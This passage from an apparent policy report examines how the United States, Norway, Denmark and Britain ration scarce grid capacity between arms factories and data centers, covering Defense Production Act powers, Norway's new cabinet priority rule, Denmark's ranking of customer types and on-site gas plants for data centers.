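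Allocation comes closest to the wartime rules, because the government could assign set amounts of power to particular users. The department's instructions treat any allocation request as "extraordinary" and require the department's senior leaders to take part. The president can no longer seize a power plant under the Act, because Congress let the authority to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

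Section 101(c) of Title I, which Congress added in 1975, also lets the president prioritize orders for equipment and services "in order to maximize domestic energy supplies". The president must find that the items are scarce, critical and essential, and that the work cannot reasonably be done without using this power. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1980) limits its use to exceptional circumstances. The section requires no connection to the military, so a gas turbine for a data center's power plant could qualify as easily as one for an arms factory.

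President Trump extended this power to the Energy Secretary in March 2026 and to the Interior Secretary in September. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) lets each of them, and the Commerce Secretary, use it independently. The order also covers energy disputes between secretaries who share the Act's main priority powers. The National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, handles these disputes first. Those involving defense infrastructure or military operations also go to the National Security Council. Both councils must work with the Department of War on those disputes, but the order does not guarantee that the defense user wins.

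Congress has kept the Defense Production Act in force through short extensions. Most of its powers were due to end on September 30, 2026, and a bill in Congress would extend them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Trump was still invoking the Act on October 23, when he declared shortfalls in energy production a national defense risk, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026). A 1975 law keeps the energy power in section 101(c) in force even if the rest of the Act expires.

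### Federal money

Title III lets the government pay for production that the market is not providing. The government can buy goods, promise to buy them, make or guarantee loans, and give grants. The Defense Department has used Title III to award the aluminum company Arconic $45.5 million for high-purity metal and Constellium $23 million for casting, CSIS reports.

The president normally has to make three findings before the government spends the money: that the item is essential to defense, that industry will not supply it in time without help, and that federal support is the best way to get it. Trump issued five such determinations on April 20, 2026, three of them covering gas, coal and petroleum, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid and Fossil* (2026).

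The determination most important for grid connections covers transformers, transmission lines, substations and other grid equipment. In the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), Trump calls the grid's age and limited capacity an increasing threat to national defense. A companion document in the Federal Register covers large-scale energy infrastructure, including buying sites, obtaining permits and financing early risks. Both use the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 to waive the Act's usual conditions.

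A determination has no effect until it is funded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* notes that President Biden issued similar findings for transformers and grid parts in June 2022. It lists the remainder of a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025 as one possible source of money. The Defense Department also asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided for 2026, but $30 billion of the request depended on a separate budget bill. Other analysts expected uncertain effects and possible lawsuits, according to S&P Global's *Impact of Trump's Defense Production Act move to boost energy supplies uncertain* (2026).

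By late October 2026 the Energy Department had announced up to $592 million for the projects listed in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026):

| Project | Federal money (up to) |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal power plants | $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| Appalachian Power transmission lines, Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
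| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

Only about 8% of the money goes to power lines. The Appalachian Power project should add about 290 MW of transmission capacity in two years, which is more than half of the steady 550 MW that CSIS's war scenario implies for the whole country. But the new capacity will serve the utility's customers in general, so a data center could take it.

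The choice of projects has drawn criticism. Roll Call notes that the department announced the pipeline and transmission awards alongside Republican congressmen facing contested elections. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that presidents of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" (Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*). The coal terminal supports his argument, since exported coal generates no electricity for American factories. The administration says the money strengthens energy security and supply chains.

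Title III also leaves state powers unchanged. Sofi points out that New York imposed its moratorium on new hyperscale data centers less than three months after the April determinations.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections and tell companies to generate, deliver or transmit power in whatever way best meets an emergency. The secretary can use this power during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, equipment or fuel, without first holding a hearing or giving notice. An order that conflicts with an environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

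In 2025 the department used the section to keep a Michigan coal plant running past its planned closing date, then renewed the order. In January 2026, before Winter Storm Fern, Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered grid operators emergency orders that would let them call on backup generators at data centers and other industrial sites as a last resort before blackouts. Several operators requested and received the orders, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*.

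A data center that runs on its own generators leaves more grid power for everyone else, including any nearby arms factory. The orders are a useful precedent for a crisis because they treated data centers as a reserve, but they protected the grid as a whole and did not single out defense users.

The text would probably allow a more targeted order, because it covers the "delivery" of electricity. In a war, the secretary could order a utility to keep supplying a titanium plant while it cut power to other customers. Using the section to give a new factory a permanent connection would be much harder to justify, because the connections it authorizes are temporary. However, repeated renewals in Michigan show that a temporary order can last a long time.

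### Defense-critical infrastructure under section 215A

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to protect the grid against attack. It requires the Energy Secretary to designate facilities that are critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. Lines, substations and other equipment that serve such a facility, but that the facility's owner does not control, count as defense-critical electric infrastructure.

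The designation has its main legal effect in a grid security emergency, which the president must declare in writing. The emergency must be caused by a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a severe solar storm. After the declaration, the secretary can order utilities to take emergency measures to protect or restore the designated equipment. Each order expires after 15 days unless the president finds that the emergency continues.

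The list does not include an ordinary winter storm or a shortage caused by too many new customers. Designation also does not improve a facility's place in a connection queue.

The government has done little with the section so far. The Energy and Defense Departments designated critical facilities in 2019 and notified the utilities that serve them. In 2020 the two departments signed an agreement to work together on the equipment, and the Energy Department announced plans for a formal program. Emanuel and colleagues found in 2026 that the partnership was still not working in practice and that the government had not acted on many recommendations its own advisers drafted in 2022. They want the National Energy Dominance Council to make it a priority.

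### Smelters, chip plants or AI data centers?

CSIS wants the government to extend these designations from military bases to factories, including titanium plants, aluminum smelters, steel mills, chip plants and the smaller suppliers behind them. It argues that a base is of limited use in a long war if the factories that supply it have stopped. Designating factories would also show officials which power lines and gas pipelines matter most. CSIS would combine the designations with faster permits and federal money, which address the long waits that section 215A does not address.

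The practical difficulty is finding the right factories. Most defense companies and agencies cannot identify suppliers beyond their main contractors, so a small plant that makes an essential alloy may not appear on anyone's list. A complete list would also help an enemy choose targets. CSIS responds that section 215A already lets the government keep such information secret, even when someone files a public records request.

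The administration has moved toward designating AI data centers instead. A May 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), directs the Energy Secretary to "initiate the process" of designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities "where appropriate". Power plants and other equipment needed to run a designated data center would count as defense-critical infrastructure. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), goes further, describing a direction to designate the data centers without the qualification "where appropriate".

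It is unclear whether the department has designated any. *Powering America's AI Future* describes the department's largest project, at Portsmouth, Ohio, without mentioning a designation. But the department told utilities directly about the 2019 designations and could do so again without a public announcement.

The order's stated reason is that AI computing at military sites and national laboratories needs a power supply that an attack or a grid failure cannot interrupt. The department claims more broadly that the country leading in AI will control military power. Emanuel and colleagues accept part of this. They think a major war would require electricity for bases, arms factories and commercial AI at the same time, which would make it harder to choose between users than it was in 1942.

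The narrow reason is persuasive for computers that do military work but weaker for a commercial campus that happens to be on federal land. At Portsmouth, the Energy Department is working with the investment company SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 GW of new generation, about 18 times the power implied by CSIS's estimate for all war production. If the department designated everything at Portsmouth, most of the demand labeled as defense could come from one site.

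The industrial side has the same problem on a smaller scale. SAFE's *Powering Prosperity* (2025) recommends that the government give industrial expansion the same national priority as AI leadership. Its five essential sectors include car manufacturing and oil refining as well as steel, aluminum and chips. Most of what those industries make goes to civilians, as would most of the Oklahoma smelter's metal.

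A priority list helps only if it leaves out most demand. The government could keep the list short by designating only the part of a site that does defense work. The May 2025 order already allows this for data centers, which the secretary may designate "in whole or in part". The secure section that the Army expects at Fort Bliss could qualify while Carlyle's commercial computers did not. The government could also protect a smelter's high-purity production, though that would be harder to separate from the rest of the plant. Partial designation would not settle which should come first when a designated data center and a designated chip plant need the same megawatts.

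### Orders cannot build a power line

A president can change within a day who is served first, but he cannot quickly add much supply. Connecting a new power plant to the grid in PJM's region used to take about two years and now takes up to eight, CSIS reports. Another 46 GW of projects there have signed agreements but still cannot begin construction. A priority rating could move an arms factory's turbine order ahead of others in a queue of six to seven years, but the customers it displaced would wait longer.

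Connecting neighboring systems gave quick results in 1941 because so many utilities still ran alone. Utilities within a region now routinely share power, so there is more to gain from connecting regions. The country has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity, but lines between regions can carry only about 85 GW, according to Emanuel and colleagues. They suggest that the Defense Department commit early to using part of a new long-distance line, which would give its builder a guaranteed income and cheaper loans. The line would still take years to build.

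In a sudden war, the quickest source of power for a factory would be another customer's supply. A 1,000 MW data center campus could cut its draw by a tenth within hours, which would free enough power for five 20 MW titanium furnaces. The grid would have to be able to carry that power to the furnaces, and their buildings, transformers and local lines would already have to be in place. Otherwise, the factory would be in the same position as the plants around Niagara in 1917, when the country had the generating capacity but not the lines.

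## How do other countries rank users when the grid is full?

Unlike the United States, Norway, Denmark and the United Kingdom set out in 2026 to change their connection rules so that some users can get priority based on what they use the power for. Norway now lets its cabinet move a single customer forward in the queue for national security. Denmark ranks customers by type and puts most data centers last, while the British government wants to move AI data centers to the front.

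### Nammo and the TikTok data center

In March 2023, Nammo's chief executive, Morten Brandtzæg, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not expand because a new TikTok data center had taken the area's spare electricity. Nammo makes ammunition and rocket motors at Raufoss, and the war in Ukraine had raised demand to a record high. The Norwegian state and a state-controlled Finnish defense company each own part of it. The local grid company, Elvia, had reportedly promised the power to the data center on a first-come, first-served basis (Dunn, 2023).

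The data center belongs to Green Mountain, a Norwegian company that builds sites for other firms. It is at Hamar, 25 km east of Raufoss, according to Silicon UK's *TikTok Data Centre Blamed For Hampering Ukraine Ammo Production*. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported that Green Mountain would build three buildings totaling 90 MW by November 2023, with an option for two more that would extend the site by up to 150 MW by 2025. Given the size of the first three, 150 MW was probably the total for all five.

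When a reporter asked Brandtzæg whether it was a coincidence that a Chinese-owned company was blocking a defense company, he said he could not rule out that it was deliberate. He offered no evidence of Chinese intent, and the site has an ordinary explanation. TikTok had long planned to keep European users' data in Europe to calm Western fears about Chinese access to it, and Green Mountain would have led the choice of location.

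Nammo did get power for its first expansion. In March 2025 the energy minister, Terje Aasland, described what had happened in a letter to parliament, Energidepartementet's *Svar på spørsmål 1-5 i henvendelse vedr. strømforsyning til industribedriften Nammo* (2025):

| Nammo's need at Raufoss | MW | Status in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, existing grid | 5 | Reserved in autumn 2023 |
| Expansion, new grid equipment due in 2026 | 2 | Reserved in autumn 2023 |
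| Extra power that Elvia classed as ordinary consumption | about 4 | Connected in autumn 2024 |
| Further need for 2026 | about 3 | Elvia was waiting for documents |
| Further need for 2028 to 2030 | 10 to 15 | Size and date not settled |

The letter comes from a minister defending his own rules, but Nammo gave the ministry much the same figure. The company said it had requested and received about 10 MW for its projects so far. Those projects include a third production line for rocket motors and a factory for the combustible cases of 155 mm artillery rounds.

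The needs in the table total 24 to 29 MW, less than a third of the 90 MW for TikTok's first three buildings. The data center therefore did not stop Nammo's first expansion, although the lack of spare capacity may have slowed it. The later stages were still uncertain in June 2026, when Nammo's spokesman, Thorstein Korsvold, said getting power for the company's new factories was crucial. The factories could add 700 jobs at Raufoss, according to ABC Nyheter's *Nammo kan få strøm til nye fabrikker etter lovendring* (2026).

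### Why Elvia had no choice

Elvia could not have given Nammo the data center's capacity. Norwegian grid companies are monopolies, and the Energy Act requires them to treat customers objectively and without discrimination. They may favor one customer over another only for grid-related reasons. National security did not count as one, according to *Endringer i energiloven mv*, the bill the Norwegian government put to parliament in March 2026. The American ban on "unduly discriminatory" treatment has a similar effect.

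Norway also places a stronger duty on grid companies to connect customers than European rules require. The European electricity directive that Norway follows lets a grid company refuse a customer if the grid lacks capacity. Norwegian law obliges the company to plan and build what the customer needs, and the customer pays a share of the cost. Everyone who applies and meets the requirements eventually gets a connection, but no one is entitled to it by a fixed date.

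By 2025 Norway's government had moved away from pure first-come, first-served. Any project that asks for 1 MW or more must convince its grid company that it is ready to go ahead. Ready projects can reserve capacity if any is available, and otherwise they join a queue ordered by the date each met the standard. A project that stops making progress loses its place. The battery company Freyr, now called T1 Energy, lost the capacity for its building in Mo i Rana after dropping its plans for a battery factory there. The regulator upheld that decision in July 2026 and passed the company's complaint to an appeals board, according to Mjelde (2026), in *Freyr taper ny runde i kraftstriden*.

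These maturity criteria can be hard for an arms maker to meet. Nammo had not yet given Elvia documents for its later expansion, whose size and timing were unsettled. An arms company may be unable to prove that a factory will go ahead until a government orders what it would make. The government says long-term delivery contracts can serve as proof, which puts part of the responsibility on the defense ministries that sign them.

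Grid companies must also reserve capacity for ordinary consumption. This covers customers below 1 MW on the regional grid, and customers below 5 MW that use less than 20 gigawatt-hours a year on the national transmission grid. The rule protects homes, small businesses, waterworks and clinics, but a new ammunition factory can easily exceed the limits.

### Section 3-8: priority for one customer

Section 3-8 of Norway's Energy Act lets the cabinet make the choice that Elvia could not, by ordering grid companies to connect a particular customer, or give it more capacity, ahead of others. Norway's parliament, the Storting, passed it unanimously in June 2026, and it took effect on July 1, according to *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) by the law firm CMS. The text in Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 82* (2026) gives the decision to "the King", which here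 means the cabinet.

The customer, the ministry responsible for its sector or the Ministry of Energy can start a case without a formal application. For an arms factory, the Ministry of Defense would advise on how critical the power is. The Ministry of Energy collects information about the local grid, existing reservations and the companies that would lose out, and prepares the decision. There is no administrative appeal, because no authority ranks above the cabinet.

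The cabinet may act only when "necessary" to protect national security interests, as Norway's Security Act defines them. These include sovereignty, territorial integrity and democratic government, and broader interests in defense, relations with other states, economic stability and the basic functioning of society. Allies' needs count, so production for other NATO countries could qualify. The law firm Sands warns in *Prioritisation of Grid Connections in Light of National Security Considerations* that this broad definition creates uncertainty for companies that have invested based on their place in the queue.

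The requirement of necessity is much narrower than the definition. Someone has to document that a specific number of megawatts serves a specific activity, and that without the activity there is a real danger to national security. It is not enough to show that the activity is important to society. The customer must normally have tried the ordinary connection process first. The government also has to consider whether the customer could:

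- use another source of energy for all or part of its needs;
- cut its power use elsewhere in the business;
- move the activity to a place with spare capacity;
- postpone part of it, or accept a connection with conditions.

The cabinet can still act if these alternatives would be disproportionately expensive or harmful.

Data centers can qualify for priority too. Norway's data center association asked the government to cover sites that support defense or other basic national functions. The government declined to include or exclude any industry and left the question to be decided case by case. A data center that runs military communications could therefore, in principle, get grid capacity ahead of a factory.

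The priority covers only the grid connection. The customer still buys its electricity on the market and pays its share of new equipment, so section 3-8 would not give a smelter the cheap power it needs. If there are no reservations to reassign, the cabinet can order the grid company to put the customer's studies and license application first, and the ministry can tell the licensing agency to do the same. This speeds up the paperwork but not the construction.

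### Reserved capacity and capacity in use

The cabinet can take capacity that another customer has reserved, but not capacity that a connected customer has begun to use. Capacity counts as in use only if it has a connection agreement and meter readings in the national database, Elhub. The government would also look at whether the customer has installed equipment that can draw the power, and a customer can lose reserved capacity even after spending money on a building.

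If a data center were running at 90 MW with another 60 MW reserved, the cabinet could give 15 MW of the reservation to an ammunition factory but could not reassign the 90 MW in use. If the data center were still under construction, all 150 MW would be open to reassignment. Developers that build in stages are therefore the most exposed to losing reserved power. TikTok was the only tenant at Hamar in August 2025, and Green Mountain still planned two more buildings there, according to Menon Economics' *Ringvirkninger av OSL Hamar i byggefasen* (2025). Any power reserved for those buildings could be reassigned until they are connected and running.

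The government excluded capacity already in use from the ranking because taking power from a connected customer would interrupt its work, while a customer in the queue would only wait longer. The duty to connect still applies to a customer displaced in the queue, which will get its power later. The state can reallocate capacity in use under other laws on rationing, requisition and business preparedness, but only in a shortage or other crisis, or under the threat of one.

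The armed forces objected to this limit because section 3-8 can't help a base in places where there are only existing customers and no reservations or planned lines. The government replied that other laws would apply if the situation were that serious. That leaves a gap in peacetime, when a base may need more power for a new mission but no crisis justifies taking it from another customer.

### Why compensation is limited

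A developer that loses its reservation could lose a lot of money and would have few ways to recover it. The state is not liable for a valid decision, because parliament has authorized it. The grid company normally isn't liable either, because the decision is outside its control, though its contracts could make it liable. The government first assumed that the customer given priority would usually pay compensation. The Norwegian Bar Association and the military's property agency questioned whether receiving priority was a wrongful act that could justify damages. The final law creates no special duty to pay.

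The state would then have to pay only where the constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights required it. The constitution forbids retroactive laws, but Norwegian courts usually accept a new rule that only restricts the future use of an existing right, unless the rule is particularly unreasonable or unjust. The government thinks a delay for national security would rarely be that unfair, and it doubts that a place in a queue counts as property. A developer that had relied on a reservation and built most of its site would have a better case than one that had only bought land.

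In September 2026 the ministry proposed a partial remedy in *Forslag til endringer i forskrift om tariffer og rapporteringsplikt for omsetningskonsesjonærer* (Energidepartementet, 2026). Displaced customers could reclaim what they had paid for grid studies and for new equipment they could no longer use, and they would generally keep the date that sets their place in the queue. The ministry states that this is not a compensation scheme, and the refund would not cover an idle building or lost rent. If the customer that moved ahead did not cover the whole refund, other electricity users would pay the rest through their grid charges.

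Limited compensation makes the power cheap for the government to use, which strengthens the case for a strict test. It also puts the risk on every large project in the queue, including factories. CMS advises data center operators to allow for this risk in their contracts.

### Is the test too strict for arms makers?

Nammo and the Norwegian defense industry association argued that companies should not have to go through the ordinary process first. Conservative and Liberal members of the Storting's energy committee shared their concern and proposed a fast track for power that matters to national and allied security. They suggested letting security override the maturity criteria or counting arms factories as ordinary consumption.

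Labour members disagreed, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra energi- og miljøkomiteen om Endringer i energiloven mv*. They argued that not every expansion by an arms company is necessary for national security, and that grid companies lack the expertise to judge which ones are. Growth in the arms industry also comes in large, unpredictable steps tied to individual contracts. If grid companies reserved capacity for it in advance, some of it might go unused while other customers waited.

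Both sides seem to have had a point in the 2023 dispute. TikTok's buildings were not finished that spring, so the cabinet could have reassigned some of their capacity under section 3-8. But Elvia found 7 MW for Nammo that autumn through the ordinary process, so a decision to take it from the data center would probably have failed the necessity test. Reassignment would be easier to justify for the 10 to 15 MW that Nammo expected to need from 2028. Going through the ordinary process before asking the cabinet for help would take a long time, however, and arms makers fear that delay.

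The cabinet does not appear to have used the power yet. In its September proposal, the ministry discusses decisions under section 3-8 only as a future possibility and expects few of them.

Military bases, as well as factories, may need grid capacity. Progress Party members of the energy committee wrote that the armed forces had been refused power for an upgrade of the Ramsund naval base while the government spent about a year preparing the bill. They mainly blamed slow construction of power plants and lines, and did not claim that a data center had taken the capacity.

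### Norway turns against an open queue

Section 3-8 deals with exceptional cases, but by autumn 2026 the ordinary queue had become the bigger political problem. *Det må bli slutt på «alle skal få» i kraftnettet* (Viseth, 2026) reports that the queue held 27,000 MW of unsorted requests, 70% of them from data centers. The duty to connect had worked well when Statnett, the national grid operator, received three or four applications a year. In late October the energy directorate warned that data center growth could raise power prices by up to 55% over the next decade if Norway did not build more generation. Its director, Kjetil Lund, suggested that the duty was no longer suitable.

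The Norwegian government changed its position within five months. In June, Aasland rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first (Solberg, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*, 2026). In August, the digitalization minister at the time opposed a licensing scheme for data centers because she thought it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, 2026). On November 9, the government announced that it aimed to introduce a licensing scheme (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026).

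*Nå må vi ta grep om datasentrene* (Breivik, 2026) reports that Statnett had already stopped letting data centers reserve new capacity. On December 3, five parties, including Labour and the Conservatives, presented a deal for a national plan and a study of a permit scheme. The Centre Party, one of the five, expects the study to be ready before the pause ends in August 2027. The deal also calls on grid companies to clear unrealistic projects from the queue regularly. The parties want to study a fee on large unused reservations, and developers that gave up would forfeit the fee. Sites that already have technical approval can still connect in the meantime, according to *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans* (Teige, 2026). The Storting has provisionally scheduled a debate for December 11.

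It is not yet clear how Norway would decide which data centers are useful enough. Viseth points out that limiting the duty to connect would not require politicians to pick industries, since grid companies could rank projects by location, size or contribution to the power system. She also expects data center companies to try hard to fit whatever categories the government chooses. Labels such as "critical infrastructure" and "existing industry" are broad enough that many could claim to fit them.

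### Denmark puts most data centers last

Denmark chose to rank customers by type. Its state-owned grid operator, Energinet, received 16 connection applications in 2020 and 124 in 2025. By summer 2026 the applications totaled 60 GW, more than eight times the country's peak demand of just over 7 GW, according to Computer Weekly's *Denmark debates ‘emergency’ energy plan to curb datacentres*. Energinet was also behind schedule with new lines. National auditors found that about 70% of its projects were late, typically by two years.

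Energinet first tried to fix the queue by itself. In February 2026 it replaced first-come, first-served with rules that favored projects with mature plans and a grid-friendly design or location. On March 2 it stopped awarding new capacity for three months because large projects were applying faster than it had expected. It then gave priority to projects that had planning permits and secure funding, were near renewable power plants and would cut their demand at peak hours. In May it tightened the criteria again, and the national utilities regulator opened an investigation into whether the criteria were legal.

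Stricter maturity criteria could not solve the problem, because there were more mature projects than the grid could handle. Energinet could not put a hospital ahead of a data center, because the law forbade it to discriminate between types of customer. Jacob Rosenberg Nielsen, who manages Energinet's strategic development, told Computer Weekly that "we need the political decision". Elvia had been in the same position in 2023.

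The new Danish government, formed in June, supplied one. Parties with about 80% of the seats in parliament agreed to an emergency plan that month, and the government introduced a bill on August 20. It gives the energy ministry the power to decide who comes first. Bloomberg's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026) describes four categories:

1. growth in demand from existing customers, new households and small businesses;
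2. projects that support electrification and the green transition;
3. batteries, including those at solar and wind farms;
4. very large users, such as data centers.

The first two have the highest priority. The other two rank lower, and their position depends partly on how much they will adjust their use to suit the grid. Operators could refuse a data center outright if there were too little capacity, whereas Norway's duty to connect allows only a delay.

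The draft bill made an exception for data centers that serve health care, defense or emergency services. The parties also agreed that data centers that help Danish companies compete might get priority. The bill did not define which data centers were useful enough or what made a project grid-friendly. A cloud company might store a hospital's records in the same building as millions of private videos, so the ministry would need to decide how much of a site's work has to be useful for it to qualify.

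Arms factories have no category of their own. On a plain reading, an expansion like Nammo's would count as growth in demand from an existing customer and go to the front without proof of a national security need. A new arms factory could be grouped with the other very large users unless it qualified as a critical function for society, which the June agreement also put first, according to Enerdata's *Danish government unveils proposal to prioritise power grid access* (2026). Existing data centers might try to claim the same priority for their own expansions, so much will depend on the ministry's detailed rules.

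Denmark appears to have passed the law in the autumn. Viseth wrote in late October that Denmark would now rank projects by their benefit to society. Tveitdal (2026) reported on November 9, in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, that Denmark had defined a socially useful data center in law and that Norway was considering doing the same.

### How much of the Danish queue is real?

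The Danish data center industry says the government is reacting to inflated demand. Merima Dzanic, strategy chief of the Danish Data Centre Association, wants the government to remove weak projects and apply stricter criteria to every sector, not just data centers. Data centers account for 15 to 20 GW of the queue. The association, using official projections, expects only 1.2 GW of data centers to be installed by 2030.

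Several facts support her. Energinet itself suspects developers and land speculators of making duplicate reservations. Cancellations doubled between 2023 and 2025. The Danish Energy Agency sharply cut its forecast of data centers' electricity use in December 2025 and assumes that two thirds of the projects in the queue will never be built. Batteries make up almost half of the 60 GW, more than data centers do, and can usually charge when other demand is low, so comparing the whole queue with peak demand exaggerates the shortage.

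Even so, a third of 15 to 20 GW is 5 to 7 GW, not far below Denmark's current peak. It is also much more than 1.2 GW, probably because many of the surviving projects would open after 2030 or grow in stages. Nielsen also said Energinet had already been building grid equipment for some of the projects canceled in 2026, while others were waiting for capacity.

If the industry's forecast is right, putting data centers last will free little power that they would have used by 2030. It could still free capacity they have applied for but will never use, though stricter maturity criteria might do that without singling out one industry. Ranking users by type is most useful if many of the proposed data centers are real and ready to build.

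### Britain moves AI data centers forward

The British government faced a similar queue but drew the opposite conclusion. Contracted offers to connect new users rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government reforms could see datacentres jump grid connection queue*. Peak demand on February 11, 2026, was 45 GW. The queue included 140 data center projects requesting 50 GW, of which 71, totaling about 20 GW, had made a financial commitment.

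In March 2026 the government proposed a list of strategically important projects that would go to the front as capacity became available, including its AI growth zones, areas chosen for AI data centers. The energy regulator, Ofgem, planned stricter conditions for joining and staying in the queue, such as deposits or fees that developers would pay if they missed important milestones. It wanted to remove unviable, stalled or speculative projects partly because they might block the data centers that the growth zones need.

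The government also named electrified industrial sites and charging hubs for electric vehicles among the projects that should benefit from the plan. A steelworks that replaces its blast furnaces with electric furnaces would fit the description. But if a steelworks and an AI data center are both strategic and need the same substation, the label gives no basis for choosing between them. The government did not name defense among its examples, so an arms factory would have to count as electrified industry or qualify for another reason.

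The Danish government thinks data centers take power from more useful customers, while the British government thinks they bring investment and growth. Neither has to prove its view in each case, whereas Norway's cabinet must do so before it moves a customer forward. The Danish and British systems are therefore faster and more predictable than section 3-8, but their results depend on which industries the government favors.

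| | Norway, section 3-8 | Denmark, emergency law | United Kingdom, March 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ranks | The cabinet, one customer at a time | The energy ministry sets criteria that grid operators apply | The government lists strategic projects, and Ofgem sets conditions for staying in the queue |
| Test | Necessary for national security, normally after trying the ordinary process | Type of customer and grid-friendliness | Strategic importance, with proof that the project is viable |
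| Data centers | No automatic priority; a site vital to national security could qualify | Last, except for sites that serve health, defense or emergency services | AI growth zones go to the front |
| Defense | Can move ahead if it passes the test | Existing factories' growth may rank first; new arms factories have no category of their own | Not among the government's examples |
| Earlier reservations | The cabinet can take them, but not capacity in use | Energinet paused new awards in March; operators can refuse some requests | Ofgem would remove stalled or speculative projects |

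## Can data centers avoid the competition with their own power or flexible use?

Queue rules matter less to a data center that can do without the grid, at least when the grid is full. Developers can build their own power plants or agree to draw less when electricity is short. Either approach can bring a site online years sooner, but on-site plants need turbines, gas and transformers that utilities and factories also want.

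### Power plants beside data centers

Engineers call on-site generation "behind the meter" because it is on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Some data centers that use it have no grid connection, while others keep one as a supplement or backup. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a 1,000 MW data center with its own 1,200 MW plant and a grid connection limited to 250 MW of imports. When the plant fails, the data center must cut its demand by at least 750 MW.

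Almost all the new plants run on natural gas. Enverus, an energy data company, expects gas to supply 29.6 GW of the 31.6 GW of on-site generation that new American industrial facilities, mostly data centers, will need between 2026 and 2030. It estimates that the quicker equipment takes 18 to 24 months to begin operating, while a large combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a steam turbine, takes up to 80 months.

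| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time to operation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines | 0.5 to 20 MW | 18 to 24 months | Less efficient; a large site needs hundreds |
| Small and medium gas turbines | Tens of MW | 18 to 24 months | Emissions jump when demand swings quickly |
| Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without a flame | Small modules in banks | 18 to 24 months | Little experience at gigawatt scale |
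| Large turbines in combined-cycle plants | About 400 MW | Up to 80 months | Full order books |

Batteries play a supporting role. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' power demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, and the company installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth it. The University of Houston's *Growing the US Electricity System* forecasts that advanced nuclear and geothermal plants will come later, as the technology matures, and that gas, solar and batteries will meet most new demand in the short and medium term.

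Developers have announced far more on-site gas power for data centers than they have built. By October 2026 they had plans for more than 100 such plants in the United States, totaling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The research firm Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Since June, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* by Cleanview's founder (Thomas, 2026). In June, Cleanview had expected only 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of the year.

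Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count 75 GW of binding equipment orders, about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026 alone. The total is more than twice what Enverus expects data centers and other industry to need by 2030. Some of the equipment will probably arrive after 2030, and some buyers have ordered turbines without a site. SemiAnalysis also sells its data to companies in this market. For these reasons, its count is best read as a measure of what developers intend.

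### Gas, permits and a place in the order book

A power plant needs a contract for firm gas delivery, which the pipeline company cannot interrupt when the line is busy. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas campus, has contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. Its pending air permit would cover 5,230 MW, about seven times as much.

At that rate, each gigawatt of engines burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full output. The plants now operating or under construction would burn about 4 billion, and all 115 GW would burn 23 billion, roughly a fifth of American gas production. Actual use would be lower because plants have spare units. Even so, Matthias Fripp of the think tank Energy Innovation told MIT Technology Review that the extra demand could raise gas prices for other users, Newsroom America reports. If it did, factories that use gas for heat and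 electricity would pay more for both.

In most places, a simple gas plant that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year needs a full federal air permit review, which can add years. With good emission controls, a plant running nonstop reaches that limit at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt campus has to use cleaner equipment, run it for fewer hours or accept the review.

The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico tried to stay just under an emissions threshold. In November 2025 it applied for permits for two plants, one with a cap of 248.9 tons. State regulators decided that a limit so close to the threshold was not enforceable in practice. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, received some 7,155 public comments, and withdrew the applications in April 2026. It then switched to fuel cells that should emit about 37 tons, but in August the state's supreme court froze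 the permit process. The gas pipeline, due that month, did not yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

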